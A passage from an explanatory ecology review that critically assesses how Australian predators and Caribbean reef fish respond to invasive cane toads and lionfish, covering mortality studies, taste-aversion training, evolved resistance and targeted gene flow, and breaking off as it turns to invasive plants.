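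Letnic, Dempster and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect adaptation by freshwater crocodiles to the invasion of a toxic prey*, followed seven waterholes on the same river until as late as 2019. They counted live crocodiles by spotlight at night and searched for dead ones by day. They found dead crocodiles at every waterhole, but only after toads arrived. Of the 71 dead crocodiles they dissected, 44 had eaten toads. Another 25 had empty stomachs, perhaps because they had vomited a toad or had taken in poison without swallowing one.

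Six of the seven waterholes had only one survey before the toads arrived, so the baseline is weak. But toads reached the waterholes in different years between 2005 and 2011, and the deaths followed them upstream. A drought or disease would have had to move up the river on the same schedule to produce this pattern.

The northern quoll also declined after toads invaded and has shown little sign of recovery. Toads killed most of the untrained quolls released in Kakadu.

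The evidence that naivety caused the deaths is stronger for these predators than for Guam's birds or Australia's lost mammals. The predators attacked toads and died from the poison, which their relatives whose ancestors lived with toads can resist. Researchers also found that teaching yellow-spotted monitors to refuse toads reduced their losses, which is strong evidence that eating toads was the cause.

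The predators' naivety is both behavioural and physical. They attack toads, and they are susceptible to the poison. A predator is in danger only if it has both weaknesses, because a resistant animal can eat toads safely and a susceptible one comes to no harm if it refuses them.

### Size and the fatal dose

Llewelyn, Bell and colleagues (2012) report in *Ontogenetic shifts in a prey's chemical defences influence feeding responses* that a toad's supply of poison falls as it develops from egg to toadlet, then rises as it grows. If poison increases in proportion to weight, a toad twice as long as another carries about eight times as much.

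A larger predator can eat larger, more poisonous toads, but its larger body also dilutes the poison. On the Victoria River, live crocodiles that researchers saw holding toads averaged 100 centimetres long, while dead ones with toads in their stomachs averaged 153. Only three of the 34 toads measured from dead crocodiles were shorter than 90 millimetres, roughly the size at which toads become adults.

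Letnic and colleagues think small crocodiles mostly survive because they cannot easily swallow an adult toad. They can eat young toads or tear off an adult's leg, which contains relatively little poison. Biting a large toad is still risky. The team watched crocodiles hold toads in their jaws for about ten minutes, and saw poison oozing from some captured toads.

Once a crocodile can swallow an adult toad, further growth probably makes it safer. Among the dead crocodiles, the typical toad was about 95 millimetres long in a one-metre animal and 110 in a two-metre one. If both species keep the same proportions as they grow, the larger crocodile weighs eight times as much but has swallowed only 1.6 times as much toad, so its dose per kilogram is about a fifth of the smaller one's. This is a rough estimate, because toad sizes varied widely and the figures come only from crocodiles that died. But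 it may help to explain why medium-sized crocodiles, between 0.6 and 1.5 metres, were found dead more often in the 2008 study than their numbers would predict.

A predator that eats a small toad may only become ill, and some predators then learn to avoid toads. But a predator whose first toad is large may die before it can learn this.

### Why some predators were spared

In *The ecological impact of invasive cane toads (Bufo marinus) in Australia*, Shine (2010) reviewed decades of research and found that many species thought to be at risk were unaffected. Many birds and rodents tolerate the toads' poison, and many frog-eating predators are reluctant to eat toads, either from birth or because they have learned not to.

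The black rat, also introduced to Australia, has changes at the two places in the pump that matter most for resistance. When researchers made the same two changes to a sheep's pump, it became 100 to 1,000 times more resistant to ouabain, a related toxin. Black rats eat cane toads in Australia.

Behaviour can also protect a predator. On the Japanese island of Ishigaki, where people have also introduced cane toads, Tobe and colleagues often saw large-billed crows eating toads killed by cars. The crows lack the best-known changes that make the pump resistant, but some seemed to avoid the parotoid glands. Torresian crows in Australia also avoid the most poisonous parts. Crows may have another kind of tolerance as well, so examining the pump's gene alone would not show whether a species is safe.

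Some bluetongues, which are large Australian skinks, may be protected from the cane toad's toxin by their exposure to a poisonous plant. Reptiles Magazine's *Australian Lizards Protected From Invasive Toad Toxins* reports that they eat an introduced plant containing the same kind of toxin. If this explains their protection, they gained the useful eco-evolutionary experience from a plant rather than an animal.

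The lace monitor is harder to explain. It lives in the forests of eastern Australia, is about as long as the yellow-spotted monitor, and probably has the same susceptible pump, since all the Australian monitors that Ujvari and colleagues sequenced did. Pettit and colleagues compared 21 lace monitor sites and 24 yellow-spotted monitor sites that toads had reached at different times or not at all. Toads had little lasting effect on lace monitors, but yellow-spotted monitors were scarce at most invaded sites, including some that toads had occupied for up to 80 years.

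Part of the reason may be where each lizard feeds. Lace monitors often hunt in trees or far from water, while yellow-spotted monitors search the edges of rivers and pools, where toads gather in the dry season. Lace monitors also have more to eat besides toads. The researchers detected an average of 1.7 small mammals per survey on the east coast and only 0.14 in the tropics, where cats and changes in fire patterns have probably reduced them. Yellow-spotted monitors remain common at a few invaded sites with unusually plentiful food, such as a fish farm and beaches where sea turtles nest.

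The food explanation is only a hypothesis. Yellow-spotted monitors were also abundant at tropical sites without toads, even though the researchers found few small mammals there. Scarce food alone therefore doesn't make these lizards rare, although it might push them to eat more toads. Whatever the reason, the lace monitor shows that a susceptible species won't necessarily collapse if it rarely has reason to bite a toad.

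### What happened to the monitors' prey?

Monitors eat eggs, young birds and smaller reptiles, so their loss helped other animals. The increase in Gilbert's dragons may be one example. *Invasive toads shift predator-prey densities in animal communities by removing top predators* reports that fledging success among crimson finches rose from 55% to 81% as water monitors declined by nearly 50% over five years. Falling predation is a likely reason, but weather and food can also affect nesting success.

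Doody, Rhind and colleagues (2017) report in *Chronic effects of an invasive species on an animal community* that snakes, turtles and even crocodiles also increased. Toads poison some crocodiles, but they can also help crocodiles by killing monitors, which raid crocodile nests. The net effect on crocodiles could differ between rivers.

These indirect effects may have made an early forecast for snakes inaccurate. *Evolution and impact of invasive species* identified 49 Australian snake species as potentially at risk, based on their diets and where they lived. Yet surveys near Darwin several years later found that several snakes expected to decline had become more common. By killing monitors, toads may have saved more snakes than they poisoned.

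By killing monitor lizards, toads may also help feral cats, a possibility that *Invasional meltdown-under* examines. Because cats eat small mammals, toads would then endanger even mammals that never touch a toad.

### Which fears came true?

By 2010 toads had driven no native species extinct. Shine concluded that they did most of their direct harm by poisoning predators that ate them, and that their indirect effects were probably about as important but harder to study. *How many of Australia’s ground-nesting birds are likely to be at risk* counted 80 ground-nesting bird species living alongside toads and found little sign of harm, although people had feared that toads would eat the birds' eggs and chicks.

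The number of animals killed turned out to be a poor guide to whether a species declined. Crossland, Brown and colleagues found in *Mass mortality of native anuran tadpoles in tropical Australia* that native tadpoles were the most numerous vertebrate victims on the Adelaide River floodplain. But *Frogs in the spotlight*, a 16-year survey of a tropical floodplain, found that none of the frog species it followed was less common at the end than at the beginning. Frogs lay many eggs, and most tadpoles die young anyway, so losing even large numbers of tadpoles may not change the adult population much.

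Shine also judged that some badly affected predators recover within a few decades. Later evidence is less encouraging for yellow-spotted monitors and for freshwater crocodiles on the Victoria River. Freshwater crocodiles breed slowly, and a population that has lost half its members would need about 44 years to recover even if the killing stopped. By that estimate, the river's crocodiles should have increased by 11 to 21% from their lowest numbers, but 8 to 14 years after toads arrived they had not increased at all. Toads were still killing some of them, and researchers found a dead crocodile with a toad in its stomach 12 years after the invasion.

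## How did Australian predators learn and evolve to cope with cane toads?

Predators that live alongside cane toads often refuse to eat them. *Shifts in the foraging tactics of crocodiles following invasion by toxic prey* compared freshwater crocodiles in places with and without toads. Crocodiles took 290 chicken baits and 262 toad baits where toads had not yet arrived, but 19 chicken baits and 5 toad baits where toads were already present.

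This difference could have arisen in three ways. Crocodiles may learn to leave toads alone. Toads may kill the crocodiles that eat them, while cautious crocodiles survive and pass their caution on to their young. Or the survivors may not pass on their caution, in which case each new generation is as vulnerable as the last.

### Learning, inheritance or loss?

A predator population can appear to have adapted to toads when it has only lost the animals that eat them. According to *Choose your meals carefully*, around 40% of monitors from toad-free areas refused to eat a toad leg, although they readily ate other food. Suppose toads reach a district with 100 such monitors and kill the 60 that would eat a toad. The remaining 40 all refuse toads, but none of them learned to do so. If their young do not inherit this caution, about 60% of the next generation will eat toads.

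Biologists can separate the three explanations by following individual animals, raising young away from toads, and comparing places that toads reached at different times.

| Explanation | Individuals followed as toads arrive | Young raised without toads | Change over decades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | The same animals stop eating toads | Eat toads as readily as before the invasion | Fast at first, then little more |
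| Inherited change | Toad-eaters die | Eat toads less readily than before the invasion | Builds up over generations |
| Loss alone | Toad-eaters die | Eat toads as readily as before the invasion | Fast at first, then little more |

In a common-garden experiment, researchers raise young from different populations under the same conditions. If none of the young has ever met a toad, learning about toads can't explain a difference between them. A less direct test is to try to teach adults from toad-free places to avoid toads. If they can't learn, learning probably doesn't explain why other populations avoid toads.

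Learning and evolution can also overlap, because natural selection may favour animals that learn quickly. Caller and Brown (2013), in *Evolutionary Responses to Invasion*, found that rainbowfish from a population living with toads were better at avoidance learning than fish from a toad-free population. This difference may have evolved, but earlier encounters with toads could also have made the fish quicker to learn.

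### Why the first toad has to be small

An animal that becomes ill after eating something new often refuses that food afterwards. Psychologists call this conditioned taste aversion. A single meal can cause it, and it sometimes lasts for many months.

A predator can learn from eating a toad only if the toad is too small to kill it. According to *Eliciting conditioned taste aversion in lizards* (Ward-Fear, Thomas and colleagues, 2016), very large toads dominate the invasion front, so the first toad a large predator eats often kills it. People training predators to avoid toads therefore use either a small live toad or the flesh of a dead one, usually with a drug that causes nausea.

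### Training quolls and monitors

In *Conditioned taste aversion enhances the survival of an endangered predator*, O'Donnell, Webb and Shine (2010) trained captive northern quolls with small dead toads containing thiabendazole, a chemical that causes nausea. They then radio-collared trained and untrained quolls and released them where there were toads. The 31 trained quolls survived up to five times longer than untrained ones, according to Scientific American's *Don't eat that*.

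Training benefited male quolls more than females. An ecology blog post, *teaching quoll that cane toads are bad* (2010), reports that 88% of trained males survived, compared with 58% of untrained males. The figures for females were 94% and 84%, apparently because females were less likely to attack toads in the first place. The trained quolls in Kakadu also outlived the untrained ones.

Yellow-spotted monitors were harder to train. Ward-Fear, Thomas and colleagues caught 16 of them near the town of Kununurra in 2011, just as toads were arriving. They fed half the lizards a sausage of minced toad with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, and gave the other half chicken. Before and after the meal, each lizard spent an hour with a live toad that was enclosed in a mesh container. One lizard clawed at the container 419 times before training and not once afterwards. The trained lizards still ate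 chicken, so they had not simply lost their appetite.

The researchers then released the lizards and tracked them for up to 60 days. Toads killed three of the eight trained lizards and four of the eight untrained ones. A lizard's loss of interest in the caged toad did not predict how long it survived. Groups of eight are too small to rule out a modest benefit from training, but the result shows that a strong aversion in captivity doesn't guarantee safety in the wild.

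In a later trial, Ward-Fear, Pearson and colleagues (2016, *Ecological immunization*) offered wild monitors small live toads, which became known as "teacher toads", as they foraged. Over the 18-month study, nine of the 16 trained monitors survived longer than 110 days, but only one of the 31 untrained monitors did. One trained monitor lived at least 482 days among toads.

Live toads may have worked better because monitors often attack in response to movement, and a sausage doesn't move. A monitor also has to recognise a toad before biting it, since even a brief bite can be fatal. But the researchers also trained one group in captivity and the other in the wild, at different sites and times, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered.

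Training monitors one at a time is impractical across a region as large as the Kimberley, in north-western Australia. Researchers, wildlife managers and Indigenous rangers have since released toad eggs, tadpoles and newly emerged toadlets ahead of the invasion, so that wild monitors could meet small toads before large ones. *Young 'teachers' help native wildlife avoid deadly cane toads* (Molloy, 2024) describes this work, which the researchers report helped to conserve monitor populations.

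### Baits for wild crocodiles

*Taste aversion training can educate free-ranging crocodiles against toxic invaders* (Ward-Fear, Bruny and colleagues, 2024) describes an attempt to train whole populations of crocodiles in the Kimberley. The researchers hung 2,395 baits just above the water, over five nights at a time. Each bait was the body of an adult toad injected with lithium chloride, with the head, parotid glands and internal organs removed to make it non-lethal. On the first and last nights, the researchers also hung chicken necks.

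Crocodiles took 92% of the toad baits on the first night and 51% on the fifth. At one isolated group of pools, they took 96% of the toads and 92% of the chicken on the first night, but 26% of the toads and 76% of the chicken on the fifth, so they had lost interest in toads much more than in food generally. Crocodiles left fewer baits uneaten where they could come and go along the river, probably because untrained animals kept arriving.

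To find out whether training saved crocodiles, the researchers compared deaths at Danggu, a gorge they baited in September and October 2021, with deaths at Roundwater, a group of unbaited pools five kilometres downstream. Toads had reached Danggu in 2019.

| Year | Deaths at Danggu | Deaths at Roundwater |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 60 (33% of crocodiles) | No figure |
| 2020 | 63 (30%) | 6 (20%) |
| 2021 | 12 (about 6%), 3 of them after baiting | 8 (40%) |
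| 2022 | 21 (11%) | 8 (36%) |

The researchers' claim that mortality at Danggu immediately fell by 95% overstates what the baits achieved, because it compares the three deaths after baiting in 2021 with deaths over whole seasons in earlier years. Crocodiles there die from about July to November, so much of the 2021 season had passed before baiting began. Only nine crocodiles had died by the time baiting ended. Either most of that season's deaths would have come later without the baits, or something else was already protecting the crocodiles.

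The 2022 figures are a better guide because they cover a full season. Danggu lost 11% of its crocodiles, about a third of the earlier rate, while Roundwater lost 36%. This suggests baiting helped, but the evidence depends on one unbaited site with only about 20 crocodiles. The researchers left just one site unbaited for ethical reasons, because they expected many crocodiles to die there.

At two other locations, where toads had just arrived, the researchers found eight poisoned crocodiles before or during baiting and none afterwards, through 2022. They had no unbaited pools nearby for comparison. They could not identify individual crocodiles, so they can't say whether the ones that ate the baits were the ones that survived.

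The training probably needs repeating. Deaths at Danggu rose in the year after baiting but stayed well below their earlier level. At Bandilngan, another gorge, the researchers put out baits again in 2022. Crocodiles took many of them at first, but lost interest faster than in 2021. Some had probably forgotten the lesson and quickly relearned it.

### Smaller heads and tougher snakes

Snakes swallow their prey whole, so the size of a snake's head limits the size of the toad it can eat. A snake with a small head for its body is less likely to swallow a fatal dose. Larger snakes are also safer, because a snake's head grows more slowly than the rest of its body.

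Phillips and Shine (2004), in *Adapting to an invasive species*, looked for these changes in specimens collected over more than 80 years. In two vulnerable species, the red-bellied black snake and the green tree snake, gape size steadily decreased and body length steadily increased with the time a population had lived with toads. Two species at low risk from toads showed no consistent change, so a general trend in climate or collecting is a less likely explanation. The study also accounted for latitude, rainfall and temperature.

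The specimens alone can't prove that the changes were inherited. If toads mainly kill small snakes, the average survivor will be longer even if the next generation is born no different. Snakes that grow up eating smaller prey might also develop smaller heads. The steady trend over decades favours evolution, because the deaths of small snakes alone should produce roughly the same shift in every generation rather than a growing one.

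For *An invasive species induces rapid adaptive change in a native predator*, Phillips and Shine (2006) collected 12 red-bellied black snakes from places that toads had occupied for 40 to 60 years and 12 from places without toads. They offered each snake a dead frog and a dead toad with its parotid glands removed. All 24 ate the frog. Six of the snakes from toad-free places ate the toad, but none from invaded places did.

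To measure resistance, the researchers timed snakes swimming around a pool before and after a non-lethal dose of toad poison. The poison slowed snakes from invaded places less than snakes from places without toads, and resistance increased with the number of years a population had lived with toads. However, this trend comes from only 13 snakes, and because toads spread south through the region, the populations with the longest exposure also tended to live farther north.

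The next experiments tested whether snakes could acquire these defences during their lives. Sixteen snakes from toad-free places each received toad toxin in either a mouse or an unfamiliar lizard, at 65% of the dose expected to kill half the snakes. Afterwards, they ate that kind of prey as readily as before. In another experiment, snakes that received four smaller doses over about a month became no more resistant than snakes given water.

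Phillips and Shine concluded that black snakes had evolved in fewer than 23 generations. Their case is strongest for resistance to the toad's toxin, which seems to have built up over time, and repeated doses did not increase it. The case for inherited avoidance is weaker. Half of the snakes from toad-free places already refused to eat toad, so toads could have killed the other half in each generation without making the young any more cautious. Phillips and Shine consider this unlikely, because food preference is highly heritable in garter snakes.

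The failure to train the snakes doesn't entirely rule out learning either, since they had to learn about mice and lizards rather than toads. Black snakes in invaded areas may also have evolved the ability to learn from one bad meal. A common-garden experiment with young snakes that had never encountered a toad could distinguish an inborn refusal to eat toads from this kind of learning.

### Inherited caution in quolls

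Ella Kelly and Ben Phillips tested whether northern quolls inherit an avoidance of toads. They compared offspring whose parents both came from populations living with toads, offspring whose parents both came from toad-free populations, and offspring with one parent from each. According to *Genomic Approaches for Conservation Management in Australia under Climate Change*, the mixed offspring responded to toads much like those with two parents from populations living with toads. This suggests that the avoidance is inherited and dominant, meaning that a quoll needs to receive it from only one parent.

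Toad avoidance would be easier to spread if it were dominant. Many genes may be involved, but if only one controlled avoidance, a quoll with two copies of the protective version would pass protection to all its young, whoever it mated with. If young with one copy later bred with unrelated quolls that also had one copy, about three-quarters of their offspring would avoid toads.

*Population genomics of a predatory mammal reveals patterns of decline* also looked for stretches of quoll DNA associated with the presence of toads. These stretches may contain genes that help quolls survive, but populations that have crashed can also diverge by chance, so the genes need separate tests.

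### Moving toad-avoiding quolls ahead of the toads

Targeted gene flow uses this inherited caution. Conservationists would move toad-avoiding quolls into a population that toads have not yet reached and let them breed with the local animals. When toads arrive, many of their offspring should refuse to eat the toads. Unlike taste-aversion training, this should keep working in later generations without further baiting, provided the trait survives in the population.

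Timing could matter a great deal. If the toads arrive first, few local quolls may be left to breed with the introduced ones. If conservationists introduce quolls many generations too early, chance or relaxed selection could remove the trait before quolls need it, much as the island quolls lost their aversion to dingo scent.

Crossing distant populations risks outbreeding depression, in which the mixed offspring do worse because they inherit a poor combination of traits or lack adaptations to local conditions. Introducing too many outsiders could also displace useful local genes.

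In May 2017, Kelly, Phillips and Chris Jolly released 54 quolls on Indian Island, which already had toads. The quolls included toad-averse animals from Queensland, animals from toad-free parts of the Northern Territory, and offspring of the two groups, according to Scientific American's *Speeding Up Evolution to Save an Australian Marsupial from Toxic Toads*. When the researchers returned in April 2018, a few young born on the island had survived. *No outbreeding depression in a trial of targeted gene flow* (2020) reports no sign of outbreeding depression in the mixed population.

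According to Smithsonian Magazine, Kelly told reporters that any quoll born on the island that reached adulthood must have inherited the trait. The survival of a few young is weaker evidence of inheritance than this suggests, because some untrained quolls from toad-free places also survive among toads, and others might learn from encountering a small toad. The trial also released quolls where toads were already present, so it did not test whether moving quolls ahead of the toad front can save an existing population. Avoiding toads also would not protect quolls from cats or habitat loss.

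Colossal Biosciences, an American biotechnology company, wants to make quolls resistant to the poison instead. Dahlstrom reports in *Colossal’s Three-Year Plan to Create Cane Toad-Resistant Northern Quolls* that the company claims editing a single gene could be enough and the first resistant quoll could be born within two to four years. The company says it has already made similar edits in the fat-tailed dunnart, a small relative of the quoll. Its plan does not show that resistant quolls can survive in the wild. Resistance can also impair the sodium-potassium pump, so researchers would have to check the animals' health.

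### Have the predators recovered?

Predators can stop eating toads long before predator numbers recover. *Choose your meals carefully* found that monitors become unwilling to eat toads soon after the invasion and remain so for at least 80 years. Yet Pettit and colleagues found that yellow-spotted monitors remain scarce at most invaded sites.

This pattern could arise even if monitors don't inherit caution. If many young monitors in every generation are still born willing to eat toads, toads would keep killing the young while the adults all looked cautious. Scarce food could also keep monitor numbers low. The adults' caution isn't perfect, either. Pettit and colleagues saw a yellow-spotted monitor eat a road-killed toad in a region toads had invaded long before, and in an earlier trial, one of ten monitors living with toads ate a toad bait.

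Lace monitors have done better, although Pettit and colleagues found fewer of them at sites that toads had occupied for 13 to 29 lizard generations, or roughly 26 to 58 years. The researchers doubt that toads caused this dip. *Anthropogenically modified habitats favor bigger and bolder lizards*, however, reports fewer lace monitors in areas with toads, and those in the bush there fled from people at a greater distance. Toads may have killed the boldest lizards, which would leave a warier population even if no lizard had learned to be wary.

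The evidence that black snakes have adapted to toads is stronger than the evidence that their populations have recovered. Reports of their initial collapse were anecdotal, and the studies of their heads, diet and resistance did not measure whether their numbers had returned. Quolls still live alongside toads in parts of Queensland after more than 80 years, but toads have eliminated many other quoll populations. Freshwater crocodiles in the Victoria River have shown no recovery.

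*Evolution and impact of invasive species* found that the toads changed too, becoming smaller and less poisonous for their size the longer they had occupied an area. The danger to predators may therefore fall even if the predators do not change. Once toads breed in an area, they also produce many small toads from which predators can learn. Training may be most useful in the first few years after toads arrive, when the first toad a predator meets is likely to be large.

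## Do Atlantic reef fish recognise the lionfish as a predator?

The red lionfish is a striped reef fish with venomous spines, native to the Indian Ocean and the western Pacific. In 1985 somebody reported one off Florida that had probably come from an aquarium. Lionfish reached the Bahamas in the early 2000s and had spread throughout the Caribbean about a decade later, according to *Ongoing removals of invasive lionfish in Honduras*. Wilcox and Hixon (2015) report that their Atlantic range extends from Rhode Island to Venezuela.

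Atlantic reef fish had no recent history with lionfish because the Isthmus of Panama has separated the tropical Atlantic from the Pacific for more than three million years. Related fish in the Pacific did, so biologists can compare the two. The isthmus is an exception to the strong connections between marine populations that led Cox and Lima, who linked naivety to unfamiliar predator archetypes, to expect little naivety in the sea.

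Lionfish hover or swim slowly toward small fish with their large, feathery fins spread, then strike from close by. Stripes, spots and trailing filaments break up their outline, and they blow jets of water that may confuse the prey. *Lionfish misidentification circumvents an optimized escape response by prey* (McCormick and Allan, 2016) reports that about 85% of lionfish strikes succeed, one of the highest rates known for a fish-eating fish, and that lionfish eat 8 to 10% of their body weight a day.

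### How much harm do lionfish do?

In 2008 the biologists Mark Albins and Mark Hixon published a field experiment that compared small patch reefs with and without lionfish. They counted recruits, the young fish that settle on a reef after drifting in open water. Within five weeks, lionfish had reduced recruitment by about 80%. Albins then tested lionfish alongside a native predator in *Effects of invasive Pacific red lionfish Pterois volitans versus a native predator* (2012). Lionfish cut recruitment by more than 90% in eight weeks and caught more than the native predator did.

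These experiments are good evidence that lionfish eat a large share of the young fish on a small reef, but weaker evidence about large reefs. Hackerott and colleagues reported in 2017 that lionfish had no apparent effect on native prey along the Belizean Barrier Reef, and argued that the experiments had used unnaturally high densities of lionfish. McCormick and Allan cite a density of 400 lionfish per hectare for parts of the Caribbean, which is one per 25 square metres. A single lionfish on a patch smaller than 25 square metres exceeds even that density. Crowding may also change how lionfish behave. A study by Benkwitt in *Invasion of Atlantic coastal ecosystems by Pacific lionfish* (2016) found that they move about and forage more at higher densities.

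Ingeman (2017) disputed the Belize conclusions and warned that managers might wrongly take them as a reason to stop controlling lionfish.

Green and colleagues (2012) partly answer the objection about scale in *Invasive Lionfish Drive Atlantic Coral Reef Fish Declines*, a survey of natural reef. They counted fish at nine sites along 15 kilometres of continuous reef in the Bahamas, where lionfish had first appeared in 2004, and examined the stomachs of 567 lionfish to learn which species they ate. Wilcox and Hixon cite the survey as evidence that lionfish cause steep declines in their prey over areas larger than a patch reef. However, all nine sites lay on one stretch of invaded coast, so the survey can't rule out another cause of the declines, such as a run of poor years for young fish.

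The experiments and the survey all took place in the Bahamas, where Albins and Hixon (2013) reported the highest lionfish densities anywhere, so the losses there may be worse than on a typical Caribbean reef.

### How close do prey come to a lionfish?

Anton, Cure and colleagues (2016) tested recognition directly in *Prey naiveté to invasive lionfish Pterois volitans on Caribbean coral reefs* by measuring how close small fish came to a lionfish's mouth. Off Abaco, in the Bahamas, they put three young white grunts in an underwater cage with a larger fish behind fine mesh, so that the grunts could see and smell it. The larger fish was a lionfish, a Nassau grouper (a native predator) or a yellowhead wrasse (a harmless control that eats invertebrates). The researchers filmed each group for two minutes and ran the trial on seven days.

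The grunts came 42% closer to the lionfish than to the grouper, and about as close to the lionfish as to the wrasse. A second experiment tested whether grunts were afraid only of Nassau groupers. They came 35 to 49% closer to lionfish than to three native predators, including the grouper. They also came 27% closer to lionfish than to a fourth, the yellowtail snapper, but that difference could have arisen by chance. Lionfish had lived around Abaco for about four years by then, so some of these grunts had probably met one.

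On open reefs the results were less clear. Anton and colleagues watched five prey species swim near larger fish. The prey stayed 25 to 30% farther from two native groupers than from lionfish, but there was no reliable difference between a native snapper and lionfish. The prey came 39% closer to the harmless wrasse than to lionfish, so they seemed to treat lionfish as somewhat dangerous. The researchers point out that the wrasses kept moving, which made those distances hard to judge. If the difference is real, the prey were only partly naive about lionfish.

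The team repeated the cage experiment off Guam, where lionfish are native. Fish from three families came 35% closer to lionfish off Abaco, in the Bahamas, than their relatives did off Guam. On open reefs they came 27% closer. Five approaches in the Bahamas were within 10 centimetres of a lionfish's mouth, while the closest approach off Guam was 25 centimetres away.

The comparison with Guam is limited because the researchers compared different species in the two oceans and, off Guam, did not test how close prey came to any other large fish. Guam's fish might keep farther away from all large fish, not just lionfish.

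If lionfish strike from a shorter distance than groupers do, prey can safely let them come nearer, so coming close isn't necessarily a mistake. Nobody knew a lionfish's effective striking distance, but Albins and Lyons had found in 2012 that the longest visible water jet reached 9.6 centimetres from the mouth. The few Atlantic fish that swam within 5 centimetres were therefore probably in danger.

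The mesh protected the caged fish, so these experiments can't show whether bolder fish are more likely to die. *Ongoing removals of invasive lionfish in Honduras* states that naivety, documented in at least eight prey species, plays an important role in how much lionfish eat. Measurements of distance alone can't support that claim.

### Why do the tests disagree?

Anton and colleagues also describe three earlier studies, which found different degrees of naivety:

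- **Threespot damselfish.** Kindinger (2015) found that they responded to lionfish much as they did to a harmless control.
- **Two species of goby.** Marsh-Hunkin and colleagues (2013) found that some of the gobies' responses to lionfish resembled their responses to a harmless control. But on more than half of the measures, the gobies reacted to lionfish as they did to a Nassau grouper.
- **Beaugregories, another damselfish.** Black and colleagues (2014) found that males came closer to lionfish than to a native lizardfish, but only when females were present.

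Some of the disagreement probably arises because the studies measured different behaviours. A goby might swim closer to a lionfish than to a grouper, yet hide from both equally readily. The beaugregory results suggest that an animal's wariness also depends on what else it is doing, so a test on lone fish could miss naivety that appears during courtship.

The available cues also differ, because a caged grunt can see and smell a lionfish from a few centimetres away, while a fish on a reef may only glimpse it. Prey might recognise a smell that lionfish share with the five native Caribbean species in their family, the scorpionfishes, but those species are rare, and fish may generalise a predator's smell only to others in the same genus. The native scorpionfish also don't look much like lionfish, since they lack the feathery fins and don't hover.

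Wild fish also differ in experience. A damselfish that has smelled an injured neighbour near a lionfish may have learned to fear lionfish, while another from the same reef has not. Tests that don't control for experience can produce different results even within one species.

### Unfamiliar or disguised?

Atlantic prey may fail to avoid lionfish because lionfish are new to them, or because lionfish are so well disguised that prey fail to recognise them even where they are native. Only the first explanation predicts that prey in the lionfish's native range will avoid it.

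| Prey | If lionfish are only unfamiliar | If lionfish are disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific prey | Avoid lionfish | Fail to recognise them too |
| Prey taught that lionfish are dangerous | Become wary | Learn little |
| Atlantic prey after many generations | Become warier | Change slowly, if at all |

Lönnstedt and McCormick (2013), in *Ultimate Predators*, reported evidence of disguise in red lionfish at Lizard Island on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, within the lionfish's native range. They tried to train young blue-green damselfish to fear predators by pairing each predator's sight and smell with skin chemicals from injured damselfish, as in the pupfish experiment. The damselfish learned to fear a rockcod, a common local predator, but never reacted to red lionfish. A rockcod ate 33% of trained damselfish in two days, compared with 94% of untrained ones. Red lionfish ate every damselfish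 within a day, trained or not.

These results warrant caution. In 2018 James Cook University, where Lönnstedt had done the work, began to consider a formal inquiry into her research there. In *Report of the Independent External Research Misconduct Inquiry*, the university's panel (Rix, Gillanders and colleagues, 2020) found no misconduct but could not establish how many lionfish the experiments had used. The researchers would have needed about 200 of each of two lionfish species if they had not reused any. The published data indicated 32 red lionfish. The research station's records, which may be incomplete, listed eight red lionfish and about five others of the same genus.

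The number of lionfish matters because results from a few fish used repeatedly may reflect the habits of those individuals. Rix and colleagues called the research "inadequately documented". The marine biologist Timothy Clark told Times Higher Education (*Whistleblowers irked as fishy research probe finds no misconduct*, 2020) that the panel had given outside witnesses no chance to provide evidence.

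The panel did not consider a separate Swedish finding that Lönnstedt had fabricated data in later research at Uppsala University. *Science* retracted her Uppsala paper, which was not about lionfish, in 2017, as The Scientist reported. *Biology Letters* issued an expression of concern about the number of fish used in another of her lionfish studies, on cooperative hunting. The journal later consulted an independent expert, who found no misconduct, and published *Correction to ‘Lionfish predators use flared fin displays to initiate cooperative hunting’* (2019).

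The idea that lionfish evade learning therefore needs support from other work. McCormick and Allan provide some, although McCormick also co-wrote the 2013 paper. They trained young whitetail damselfish to fear both rockcod and lionfish. The next day they let each damselfish see, smell, or both see and smell a rockcod, a lionfish or a harmless butterflyfish, then startled it by dropping a weight into the water. Compared with damselfish that had sensed a butterflyfish, those that had sensed a rockcod reacted sooner and swam faster and farther, but those that had sensed a lionfish reacted no better.

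According to the paper's abstract, lionfish cues had no effect compared with the controls. In the detailed results, however, damselfish that had sensed a lionfish or a butterflyfish swam faster and farther than the controls, though less so than those that had sensed a rockcod. Only their reaction time matched the controls. So the damselfish apparently noticed the lionfish but did not treat it as more dangerous than a butterflyfish. This suggests that any disguise works by making a lionfish seem harmless rather than by hiding it. The experiment used only three individuals of each larger species, so the quirks of particular fish could also have affected the results.

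Red lionfish are rare around Lizard Island and kill few prey there, so local damselfish may never have evolved an inborn fear of them. Rarity doesn't explain why damselfish also failed to learn that fear through training, though, since the same training taught them to recognise rockcod as a predator.

Off Guam, however, the blue-green damselfish, which ignored lionfish in the 2013 tanks, was one of the species that stayed at least 25 centimetres away from them. The tank fish were newly settled and about 13 millimetres long, while Guam's fish had been living on reefs with lionfish. But the Guam study recorded only 35 approaches across all species. A better test would expose prey in both oceans to a lionfish, a familiar predator and a harmless fish, and record deaths as well as distances.

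Lönnstedt and McCormick acknowledge that disguise alone can't explain the invasion. It would help lionfish in both oceans, yet they can be up to 15 times as dense in the Atlantic as in the Pacific. Atlantic lionfish may have escaped enemies that limited them in the Pacific, but Anton and colleagues note that predators and parasites may not control them strongly there either. Naivety could explain part of the difference by making Atlantic prey easier to catch.

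### Are prey becoming warier?

Anton and colleagues ran their tests in 2009 and 2010, about five years after lionfish reached Abaco. They found that individual prey varied in how close they came, a difference that natural selection could act on, and suggested repeating the trials later. Without a repeat on the same reefs, nobody can say whether prey there have become warier.

Marine prey can respond to a long-established invader. In Papacostas and Freestone's tests, clams dug deeper near a European green crab than without one, and green crabs have lived in New Jersey since at least 1817. Reef fish may adapt more slowly than their short lives suggest, because their larvae drift and the young of wary parents may settle far away. But lionfish now live on so many Caribbean reefs that caution should be useful wherever the young settle.

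*Precipitous Declines in Northern Gulf of Mexico Invasive Lionfish Populations* (2020) reported that lionfish numbers fell steeply after a skin disease that causes ulcers appeared among them. If lionfish stay scarce in an area, their prey could recover without becoming any warier, and selection for wariness would weaken.

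## Do invasive plants win with chemicals that native plants have never met?

Diffuse knapweed grows among grasses and other wild plants in the foothills of the Caucasus without taking over. In western North America, it crowds out many plants from the same genera as those neighbours. Ecologists usually explain such a change by the introduced plant's escape from the insects and diseases that held it back at home. The ecologist Ragan Callaway wondered whether the neighbouring plants mattered too. If knapweed were just better at taking up water and nutrients, it should also beat its similar neighbours in the Caucasus.

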